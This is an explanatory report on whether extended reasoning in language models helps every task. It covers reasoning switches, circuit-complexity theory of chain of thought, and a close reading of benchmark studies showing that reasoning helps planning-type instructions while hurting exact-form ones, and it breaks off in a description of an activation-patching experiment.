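# Does Switching On Extended Reasoning Improve a Language Model at Everything?

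## What changes when reasoning is switched on

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each new token depends on the input and on every token the model has already produced. With extended reasoning switched on, the model first writes working text, called the reasoning trace, and then writes its final answer with that trace as part of its input. Developers usually call this "thinking". Many models let the user turn the trace off or choose how much of it to allow.

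OpenAI says its models' reasoning traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request. The company hides the raw trace from developers but bills for it as output, and the trace shares a token limit with the answer. A long trace can therefore use up the limit before the model starts its answer, which this report calls overflow. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting. If an evaluator sets a tighter limit and marks every missing answer as wrong, the score partly reflects the limit as well as the model's ability.

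### How the switch works

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one string of text, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. The code that builds this string is the chat template, and in open models it often contains the switch for reasoning. One example is Qwen3, a family of openly downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. With reasoning on, according to Qwen, the model writes its trace inside a marked block and then gives its response. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that with reasoning off, the template itself writes the block's opening and closing markers with nothing between them. The model continues from a point where the trace already seems to be over, so it goes straight to the answer. Both modes use the same weights, the numbers that training fixed, and differ only in a few tokens at the end of the prompt.

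"Off" is thus a cue that the model learned to follow, and it applies only to the marked block. Reasoning can still appear in the answer, which is called thinking leakage. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking* page, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers may still contain reasoning-style text after a developer sets the thinking budget to zero.

Most commercial models now have an effort setting instead of a simple on/off switch. OpenAI's full scale runs from none through minimal, low, medium, high and xhigh to max, though few models accept every value. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation describes its five-level setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and two features of the setting complicate experiments. First, it affects all the tokens in a response, so lowering it also makes tool calls (requests by the model to run a search or a program) fewer and terser. Second, the amount of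 reasoning varies with the question. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide, Claude models almost always write a trace at high effort but may skip it for simple queries at medium. Google Cloud likewise warns that its models may answer some requests without a trace, whatever the developer has set. Someone testing a model at medium effort therefore has to count the reasoning tokens to find out which items it reasoned about.

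### What the models of late 2026 allow

Most of the leading models no longer allow reasoning to be switched off. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* reference, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 could not run without reasoning, while GPT-5.1 ran without it by default. OpenAI kept the option to switch reasoning off through GPT-5.6 and removed it in GPT-6 Astra. The current options, according to the developer pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud, are as follows.

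| Model | Result when a developer asks for no reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Error |
| GPT-5.6 | Works |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Error at every effort level |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Error, but a separate setting removes the trace before the answer and keeps reasoning between tool calls (high effort or below) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Works at high effort or below |
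| Gemini 4 Argon | No such level; the choice is low, medium or high |

The two Claude exceptions apply only to developers. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* article says that users of the Claude app cannot turn thinking off for Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 either. Asking a model in plain words not to reason no longer works reliably. Claude Fable 5.1 usually obeyed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that in the company's tests, Fable 5.2 still reasoned at medium effort and above when given such a line. Reasoning may also be getting harder to turn off in open models. The volunteer-run *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* repository on Hugging Face reports that the official template for Qwen 3.8 throws an error when a user tries to disable reasoning, and that the model's very high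 default effort often uses up the token budget before any answer appears.

A clean comparison of reasoning on and reasoning off needs a model that still has both modes, which today means older models, some open ones and small commercial ones such as Haiku 5.5. Outside evaluators can't switch reasoning off in the newest systems, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can only compare less reasoning with more.

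### Five comparisons that share a name

Researchers and vendors use "reasoning versus non-reasoning" to describe at least five different experiments, and a result from one may not hold in another.

The oldest way to switch on reasoning is the step-by-step prompt. The evaluator adds a sentence such as "think step by step" to the question and compares the answers with and without it. The model's weights stay the same, but the wording of the prompt changes. The steps also appear in the visible answer, so they would break an instruction to reply in exactly fifty words.

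A same-weights comparison avoids both problems by using the model's own switch. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five sizes of Qwen3 in both modes on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. Both modes received the same task prompts, with only the template's signal changed, and Senthil Kumar removed the reasoning trace before scoring. This is the cleanest design available for a finished model, but the final answers may still differ in length, and the developer may not have trained both modes equally well.

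The comparison can also depend on decoding, the rule the system uses to pick each next token. Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, in both modes. The Qwen3 model card, reproduced in FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Highlights*, warns that greedy decoding can degrade performance and cause endless repetition, and it recommends separate random-sampling settings with reasoning off. Using one decoding rule throughout may put one of the modes at a disadvantage, but following the developer's advice for each mode changes two things at once. Some of the loss that Qwen3 shows with reasoning on could come from the decoding rule, so a careful study would report results from both approaches.

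In an effort sweep, the evaluator runs one model at several effort levels, again with weights and prompts fixed, and plots the scores. If the model always reasons, the sweep can't include a score without reasoning. Effort also changes tool use, so a better score on a long task may come as much from extra searches as from a longer reasoning trace. The sweep can still show the effort level at which scores stop improving. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic states that high effort already provides most of the capability gain, and that gains above that level are uneven and depend on the task.

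A sibling comparison compares a reasoning model with a separately trained non-reasoning model from the same family. The two may have the same starting point, but their weights differ and their training data may too, so it is hard to attribute any difference in performance to the reasoning trace.

Finally, researchers can train two copies of one base model on the same questions, one on worked reasoning traces and the other on answers alone, and compare the results. Both copies start with the same weights and see the same questions, but the one trained on traces learns from more text because traces are long. Training is also expensive, so the models tend to be small. This method measures the effect of learning to reason, whereas a user who can switch reasoning on in a finished model wants to know the effect of using the trace.

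### How an average can stay still while the answers change

Suppose a test has ten items in two subtasks, a subtask being a part of a test that measures one narrower ability and has its own score. Items 1 to 5 are arithmetic problems with several steps. Items 6 to 10 each ask the model to repeat a line of text exactly. One model takes the test in both modes. (The example is invented.)

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
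|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Reasoning on | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Flip | | | helped | helped | | | | hurt | hurt | |

The model passes six of the ten items in each mode, so its average is 60% both times and the delta (the score with reasoning on minus the score with it off) is zero. But four of the items are flips. The model passes items 3 and 4 only with reasoning on ("helped") and items 8 and 9 only with reasoning off ("hurt"). In the profile, which is the set of subtask scores, arithmetic rises from 40% to 80%, a delta of +40 percentage points, and exact repetition falls from 80% to 40%, a delta of −40.

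The algebra is short. If reasoning helps *h* items and hurts *u* items out of *n*, then

delta = 100 × (*h* − *u*) / *n*

flip rate = 100 × (*h* + *u*) / *n*

An average depends only on the difference between *h* and *u*, so it is the same whether reasoning changed nothing or caused large but equal changes in both directions.

Real models come close to the invented case. Senthil Kumar also tested four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family. One of them, Hunyuan-7B, passed 63.40% of the IFEval prompts both with reasoning off and with it on, but 23.5% of the prompts changed outcome between the two runs. Among the Qwen3 models, the averages fell by 0.55 to 3.52 points, while 10% to 20% of the prompts changed outcome.

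A high flip rate can occur even when reasoning does not trade one ability for another. Some items are borderline, so any small change can flip them, and with random sampling, two runs in the same mode will also disagree on some items. In the invented example, the pattern that suggests a trade is that both helped items were in arithmetic and both hurt items were in repetition. If each subtask had contained one helped item and one hurt item, the flip rate would still have been 40%, but both subtask deltas would have been zero. Statistical tests can assess whether a lopsided pattern is too strong to be chance, but ten items are too few to settle the question.

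### Two views of what reasoning does

Some hold that reasoning is a general improvement whose only drawbacks are added time and expense. The extra tokens give the model more computation per question and a place to store intermediate results, and a well-trained model can shorten or skip the trace when a question needs neither. Ability should therefore rise or stay level. When a score falls, people who hold this view look for a fixable fault, such as a token limit set too low, the wrong decoding rule or careless training of one mode. The vendors' advice is mostly consistent with this view. OpenAI recommends running without reasoning when speed is critical and reasoning brings no benefit, and it describes higher effort as a route to higher-quality responses. Anthropic recommends high effort for strict instruction following in Claude Haiku 5.5, although many would expect long deliberation to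 interfere with that ability.

The rival view is that reasoning makes a model better at some things and worse at others. Its proponents argue that, as described above, every token of the answer depends on the reasoning trace, including its useless and mistaken parts. An answer written after two thousand tokens of reasoning therefore depends on different text than one written directly after the question, and they see no reason why that difference should help with every task. Senthil Kumar interprets the IFEval results this way, with some prompts improving while others worsen. The vendors' pages also offer a little support for this view. For the older Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic warns that maximum effort can lead to "overthinking" on some tasks that need structured output.

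If reasoning is a general improvement, switching it on in the same model should raise scores on every subtask or leave them nearly unchanged. Answers should change from right to wrong about as often as they do between two runs in the same mode. Any losses should shrink when the evaluator raises the token limit and uses suitable decoding settings, and they should fade in newer models. If reasoning instead redistributes performance, the same subtasks should lose each time, across model sizes and developers, while others gain. Those losses should appear on items where the model finished its reasoning and gave an answer. A loss on every subtask would fit neither view and would suggest a broken setup.

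The strict form of the first view is a universal claim, so one well-replicated loss refutes it. A looser form is harder to refute, because its holders can attribute each loss to immature training. They can test that explanation only on models that still have both modes, or by checking whether a subtask score that falls as reasoning effort rises in one generation of models stops falling in the next.

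## Why written steps help, and on which tasks

The best-understood benefit of a reasoning trace comes from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. A transformer computes each new token by sending information up through a stack of layers once, with nothing returning from a higher layer to a lower one. The number of operations it can do one after another in each pass is therefore nearly the same for easy and hard questions. A longer prompt adds parallel work but very little sequential work.

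Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimated this limit for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, by bounding the longest sequence of basic arithmetic operations between reading the text and producing a token. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations, and at the model's maximum length the bound is 11,662. Many of these operations are routine sums inside a layer, so the number of useful reasoning steps is much smaller. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used a related measure and found that serial depth per token in open models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

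A trace gets around the limit because every token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, which starts again from the first layer. A trace of a thousand tokens allows a thousand passes in sequence. Researchers usually call such a trace a "chain of thought".

### Tracking a shuffled list

A model might be asked which letter ends up first after a series of swaps in a list of five letters. With reasoning on, it can write out the new list after each swap.

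| Positions swapped | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 3 and 4 | C E D B A |
| 2 and 3 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 5 | A D E B C |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap, so every step is easy. The same method works for six hundred swaps as well as six, as long as the model makes no mistakes. If the model has to answer at once, it must combine all the swaps in a single pass. It can't count how often each position comes up, because the order of the swaps matters. Doing the first two in reverse order gives E A C D B instead of B E C D A.

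A model can still process more than one swap per layer in a single pass. Two neighbouring swaps combine into one rearrangement, two of those rearrangements combine into another, and so on, so 64 swaps take six rounds and 1,000 take about ten. But the number of layers is fixed, and a long enough series of swaps will need more layers than the model has.

### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, where a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem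 in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking the order of five items through a series of rearrangements is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so if it were also in TC⁰, the two classes would be the same.

Earlier work had shown that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the added power depends on the number of steps the model may write for an input of length *n*.

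| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems a computer can solve with logarithmic memory |
| About *n* | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of remembered states, including the shuffled list |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The separation between no steps and *n* steps assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which is widely conjectured but unproven. A similar conjecture about memory is needed to show that log *n* steps are too few for tasks such as finding whether a route connects two points in a one-way network. The positive results also assume a slightly idealised transformer, with a simplified form of attention (the operation that lets a token draw on earlier ones) and a modified normalisation step. The upper limits hold without those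 changes.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by proving that a transformer of fixed depth can use *T* written steps to imitate any circuit with *T* gates. At each step the model looks up the two values that feed the next gate, computes the gate's output and writes it down. Later steps can read that output as ordinary input, so the depth of the circuit no longer matters. They also showed that without written steps, a transformer that rounds every calculation to a fixed number of digits falls into a class even smaller than TC⁰. Circuits in this smaller class can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones, a limit that doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

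These theorems leave much open about how any particular model will perform. They prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. They concern inputs of unlimited length, while a user might ask about a list with only twenty swaps. A model also "fails" in the worst-case sense if it gets a single input wrong, so a model without a trace might still solve a problem outside TC⁰ nearly every time.

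*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last of these gaps. It defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. For a task related to the shuffled list, with 60 possible end states, the ceiling on random inputs approaches 1 in 60, the same as guessing. (This too depends on the conjecture, since a TC⁰ circuit could otherwise solve the task perfectly.) Any accuracy above guessing that a transformer achieves on long inputs to that task has to come from the content of the trace, however the transformer was trained.

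### Trained models with and without their steps

Small models behave much as the theory predicts. When Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose rearrangements of five items, accuracy without written steps mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing one of five answers. They also ruled out extra training information as the reason models with written steps do better. Models that received every intermediate result as a training target, but could not write the results down and reuse them, still did worse on tasks that need sequential work than models that wrote their steps.

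He and colleagues measured how much of the series a model can track in one pass. Without a trace, a two-layer model correctly tracked about 8 elements, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. With a trace, four-layer models were perfect at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished trace with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, against 1.7% for guessing. Extra tokens therefore help on this task only if they carry intermediate results. Models that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, also stayed at the guessing rate.

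Full-sized language models fit the theory less closely. He and colleagues put the same problem into words, describing an object that goes through a series of rotations, and gave it to Qwen3 models. With its full trace, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% right after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without the trace, no model exceeded 3% at any length. Limited depth can't explain the failure at four rotations, because the researchers' own eight-layer model could track over a hundred. Without the trace, the Qwen3 models also failed on easier versions that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, so they had apparently never learned to do this kind of problem in one pass.

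On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, removing the reasoning trace lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the trace's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the models could still find the sentence that stated the answer. The drop from removing the trace probably overstates what a user would lose by switching reasoning off, because each model had to state its answer immediately, whereas a model in its normal non-reasoning mode can write some working in the visible answer.

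Even so, the models solved between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems without a trace, and the largest model did best. The set of tasks that need a trace is also shrinking. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a human, and finds that the length of task models can do without a trace doubles roughly every year, about half the pace of progress with a trace.

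### The pattern in 2024

If written steps help mainly by storing intermediate results, they should help most on tasks with many such results. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues found this pattern in the models of that time. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompting with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or following a program, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

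Published papers may favour tasks on which a method works, so the team also ran its own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 41.6 points on a harder mathematics set. Written steps made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Scores did rise on a few datasets outside mathematics, including StrategyQA, which was designed around questions that break down into steps.

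The best-known result concerns MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many school and university subjects. Up to 95% of the total gain from step-by-step prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. The equals sign is a convenient but imperfect marker for mathematics, because a question is also classed as mathematical when the sign appears only in the response. The split therefore shows that reasoning helped where models wrote equations, but it does not fully separate the effect of the kind of question from that of the model's approach.

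Sprague and colleagues then asked which part of the work the steps improve. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and compared three ways to get an answer from it: the model stated the answer directly, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to software that ran it. For many models and datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain, and working through it in writing accounted for much more. Running the plan in software usually gave the best results. This supports the storage explanation, since carrying out a plan is the part that produces intermediate results. A model with a code tool may therefore gain less from a long trace on these tasks.

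### How far the pattern holds for reasoning models

Sprague and colleagues tested prompts on models that mostly had no special training in long reasoning. Developers have since trained models to use a reasoning trace, often by rewarding correct final answers, and that training could extend the benefit to other tasks. But *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, still describes the gains as strongest on symbolic and multi-step tasks, and adds that verbal reasoning may hurt performance on tasks that rely on implicit cognition.

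Adding "Think step by step" to a prompt is a common test, but it is a poor guide for models that already reason by default, because the instruction is redundant. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, added it to 198 difficult science questions and asked each question 25 times. The average scores of three reasoning models changed by only +2.9, +3.1 and −3.3 points. The results for older, non-reasoning models are more informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7, but the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points. So written steps can help a model answer hard questions while making it less reliable on easy ones.

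The gains from reasoning training seem to depend on what the training covers. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) compares reasoning models that accept images with their non-reasoning counterparts. The open models often gained only a little across varied tasks, possibly because their developers had trained them mainly on mathematics with checkable answers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained on a wide range of tasks, including 24.7% on algorithmic problems. The models in each pair also differ in training, so the written reasoning may not have caused the gains.

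For reasoning to raise a score, the task must also leave room for improvement. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Gemma4-31B with reasoning on and off, using the same weights, and found essentially identical scores on four character-level tasks. The model was already close to perfect on these tasks, so the result reveals little about whether reasoning could help on harder versions.

### Four effort levels on one ordering problem

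When GPT-5.4 was tested at different levels of reasoning effort, the gain from reasoning grew and then broke down within a single task. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a line of people through shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob". They asked whether the person at one end was in front of, or behind, the person at the other. They used nine line lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 problems at each length. Each problem also had an equivalent version, with the same answer, that reversed some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffled the order. The model had to answer only yes or no, so it could not work through the problem in its visible answer.

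The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original | 4 to 1,024 people, equivalent | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

Raising reasoning effort from none to low added 20.6 points on the original wording and used about a thousand reasoning tokens per question. Higher effort added only another two points on average, but it made a difference on the longest lines. In lines of 1,024 people, the model gave matching answers to the two versions only 78% of the time at low effort, while accuracy at medium and high effort remained almost perfect.

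At 2,048 people, high effort raised accuracy on the original wording from 67% to 94%. On the equivalent wording, accuracy at high effort was 65%, no better than with no reasoning, even though the model used more than 16,000 reasoning tokens per question and none of these answers ran out of tokens. Averaging the two wordings would show a gain of about 12 points and obscure that all of it came from the original wording. Low effort scored 14.5 points below no reasoning on the equivalent wording, too large a gap to attribute to chance with 200 questions. The paper's agreement figures imply that at low effort the model gave the same one of its two possible answers to about nine questions in ten, so it was mostly defaulting to that answer.

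The extra length may not be the only cause of the drop, because Jiang and Zhai also changed how they selected statements for rewording at 2,048 people. In addition, a person at the end of the line appears in only one statement, which reveals which end it is. A model can therefore answer correctly by finding one statement in a long text, without working out the whole order. The gain from reasoning may reflect a more careful search as much as longer deduction.

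In the same study, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on sometimes reached its 24,000-token limit before finishing an answer. All its finished answers to the original problems were correct, but its score on them drops to 87% if unfinished answers count as wrong.

### Equal size and equal cost

All these comparisons hold the model constant and let the reasoning version use more compute. A developer with a fixed budget could instead spend the money on a larger model that answers directly. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested this alternative in *Scale or Reason?*. They had one teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answer the same prompts with reasoning on and off. They then trained small "student" models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other, and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

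With 1.3 million general-purpose training examples, the students trained on traces usually won. The table shows their lead in percentage points.

| Task type | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
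| Mathematics, multiple choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |

The larger student models still gained most on mathematics, but the gains on general tasks were much bigger than those Sprague and colleagues found with prompting. Training models to reason seems to extend the benefit beyond mathematics, at least in models large enough to use it. But part of these gains may come from the extra text, since the reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the direct answers.

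Different training material could reverse the result. When Boizard and colleagues used 300,000 mathematics examples instead, learning from traces lowered scores on general open-ended tasks at every size, by 23.6 points in the smallest students and 1.6 in the largest. Students that learned direct answers to the same problems stayed competitive on general tasks, so the drop came from combining narrow material with the reasoning format. Across both sets of training material, students trained on traces did better in 28 of the 40 comparisons at equal size and worse in 12.

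With equal training computation, a larger direct-answer student usually did better than a smaller reasoning student. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B direct student needed a fifth of the training computation to match a 3B reasoning student. On open-ended mathematics, a 7B direct student matched a 1.5B reasoning student with 1.6 times less training computation. The paper is inconsistent about larger students. According to one passage, no reasoning student of any size matched a direct student trained with equal computation, but another passage lists reasoning students of 7B and above among the most compute-efficient on open-ended tasks. In both passages, reasoning gives more benefit for the computation it uses as models grow.

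Boizard and colleagues also compared how much computation the models used to answer. On open-ended questions, the reasoning students came close to the best accuracy available for the computation they used, and some reached it. On multiple-choice questions they fell well short of it, because their outputs were 10 to 15 times as long as the direct ones. The researchers found the same split in law, programming and physics, and concluded that answer format predicts the value of reasoning better than subject does. That conclusion takes computation into account. In accuracy alone, the 7B students gained as much on multiple-choice mathematics as on open-ended mathematics.

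A developer may be able to combine direct answers and traces in training. Students that learned from direct answers first and then from traces got most of the benefit when traces made up only a quarter of the examples. Students trained on a shuffled mix, with traces in a quarter to a half of the examples, improved at mathematics and still gave short answers. When traces made up more than half of the mix, students began to write long traces for everything.

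## Instruction following: better planning, worse exact form

Written steps help most on tasks with intermediate results, and many instructions involve none. A model can understand "use no commas" immediately, but it must then avoid commas for several hundred words. IFEval, the test that Senthil Kumar used, consists of instructions like this. Its 541 prompts contain 834 instructions of 25 types, and an answer passes only if it obeys every instruction in its prompt.

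The table gives the percentage of prompts that passed in each mode, and the percentages that reasoning helped and hurt.

| Model | Off | On | Delta | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
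| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B passed 26 prompts it had failed without it and failed 29 it had passed, a net loss of only three. In smaller Qwen3 models, reasoning mostly changes more results and causes larger net losses, but the 32B model also loses more than the 8B and 14B models, so size alone doesn't explain the losses.

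Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 runs with two other random seeds, and every average moved in the same direction as before. This check is weak because greedy decoding doesn't use the seed. A better baseline would be the share of prompts whose result changes between two sampled runs in the same mode.

### Three groups of constraints

Senthil Kumar compared the two modes on each of the 25 instruction types to see which gained and which lost, then sorted the types into three groups. The deltas below pool all five Qwen3 models.

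| Group | Types of instruction | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Number of words; frequency of a letter; minimum number of highlighted sections; number of placeholders; number of paragraphs with a set first word in one of them | +5.3 |
| Precision (9 types) | No commas; all capitals; all lower case; quotation marks around the answer; exact closing phrase; repeating the prompt; two separated responses; a postscript; answering in a set language | −8.5 |
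| Neutral (11 types) | JSON format (a strict notation for data); title; required, forbidden or counted keywords; number of sentences, paragraphs or bullet points; and others | +0.6 |

The names "planning" and "precision" reflect an interpretation. Planning instructions require the model to keep track of something across the whole answer, which it can do in the reasoning trace. The model usually fails a precision instruction if it gets a single character or phrase wrong, and preparation can't eliminate that risk.

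But Senthil Kumar assigned a type to the precision group because its score fell consistently in Qwen3, and named the group afterwards by looking for what such types had in common. The −8.5 is therefore not independent evidence that reasoning harms exact form, since any group chosen for its falling scores will have a negative average. The group names also fit imperfectly. Counting sentences or bullet points takes as much tracking as counting words, yet both are in the neutral group. JSON is also in that group, although one missing bracket can make a JSON answer unreadable.

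### The same groups in a second family

A fair test needs models that played no part in drawing the groups. Senthil Kumar kept the groups fixed and applied them to the four Hunyuan models, with these deltas:

| Group | 1.8B | 4B | 7B | A13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Precision | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Neutral | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

Reasoning improved planning and reduced precision in all four families, including the three where it raised the overall average. This is the study's best evidence that reasoning redistributes performance. If reasoning were a general improvement, scores on a group of instructions chosen using one family's results should not keep falling in another. The same split can lower the average in one family and raise it in another, depending on the size of the gains and how many instructions of each kind the test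 contains.

The four models come from one developer and answered the same prompts, so their results are not four independent confirmations. The Hunyuan figures give each type of instruction equal weight, regardless of how many prompts use it, so their size is not directly comparable with that of the pooled Qwen3 figures.

### Longer answers and unfinished traces

Reasoning might harm exact form simply by making answers longer, since a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. In the 1.7B model, the median answer grew by 16 words and the mean by 67. In the larger models, the median shrank slightly while the mean grew by 11 to 34 words, which means a few answers became much longer. Senthil Kumar therefore recalculated the Qwen3 deltas using only pairs of answers with similar word counts.

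| Allowed difference in length | Pairs kept | Planning | Precision | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

After matching for length, most of the precision loss disappears but the planning gain remains. This does not prove that length caused the loss, because breaking an instruction can change the length. For example, a model that fails to repeat the prompt writes a shorter answer, and the matching then discards that failure. Senthil Kumar therefore presents the figures as a robustness check, not a causal estimate.

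Unfinished traces are another possible explanation. Five models with 834 instructions each give 4,170 cases, but one of the paper's trace analyses counts only 3,868 with a valid trace. If the trace never ended in some of the other 302 cases, the scoring may have treated it as an answer. The scoring rule the paper describes for a later experiment deletes a trace only if it has both an opening and a closing marker. A rambling trace scored as an answer would contain commas and lack the required closing phrase, so it would fail most precision instructions, but its length would help it pass an instruction to write at least 300 words. Matching responses by length would then remove that trace from the comparison.

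This is only a suspicion, but 7% of cases would be enough to explain much of the difference between a loss of 8.5 points and one of about 2. Scoring only the completed traces would settle it. The planning gain looks more reliable. In the 773 planning cases for which Senthil Kumar analysed the trace, reasoning helped in 73 and hurt in 39, a net gain of 4.4 points.

### When the trace states the rule and the answer breaks it

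A model might also break an instruction because it never considered that instruction while reasoning. To test this, Senthil Kumar used a cross-encoder, a small model trained to judge how well a passage matches a search query. It compared overlapping pieces of each reasoning trace with a description of the instruction, and the best match became the trace's relevance score. It scored the true description higher than descriptions taken from other prompts in 49 of 50 cases.

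The relevance of a reasoning trace barely predicted whether the answer passed. The correlation was +0.15 for neutral instructions, +0.02 for planning and −0.05 for precision. Traces for planning answers that passed without reasoning but failed with it had the highest average relevance of any group, although there were only 39 such answers. For precision, a second measure of similarity gave a correlation of +0.21, so the sign of that correlation depends on the measure.

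Two examples show how a relevant trace can fail. Qwen3-1.7B was asked to write two poems totalling at least 300 words. It planned 150 words for each, and its answer ended with a stated word count of 300, but the checker counted 247. Qwen3-4B was asked to write a form for evaluating an employee named Clarissa, using the letter *i* fewer than six times. After a long count in the trace, it reached a total of five, but the answer contained 69.

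Senthil Kumar describes both cases as an "execution gap" between a sound plan and a faulty answer. That description fits the poems, but in the second case the plan was wrong. The model got its total by counting headings, ignored most of the text below them, and counted an *i* in "Teamwork", which has none. The relevance score can't distinguish these two kinds of failure because it measures whether the trace is on topic, not whether the counting is right.

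Models are even worse at following instructions about the reasoning trace itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) told open reasoning models to reason in a certain language, format or length, and even the best model did so in fewer than 25% of its traces.

### A patching experiment that may have changed nothing

Senthil Kumar's last analysis tried to locate the flips inside the network. It used activation patching, where activations are the values that a network computes for each token at each layer. For an item that passed in one mode and failed in the other, the procedure had three steps:

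1. Run the prompt in the passing mode and save the output of one component in one layer.
2. Run the prompt in the failing mode, and replace that component's output with the saved values while the model reads the prompt.
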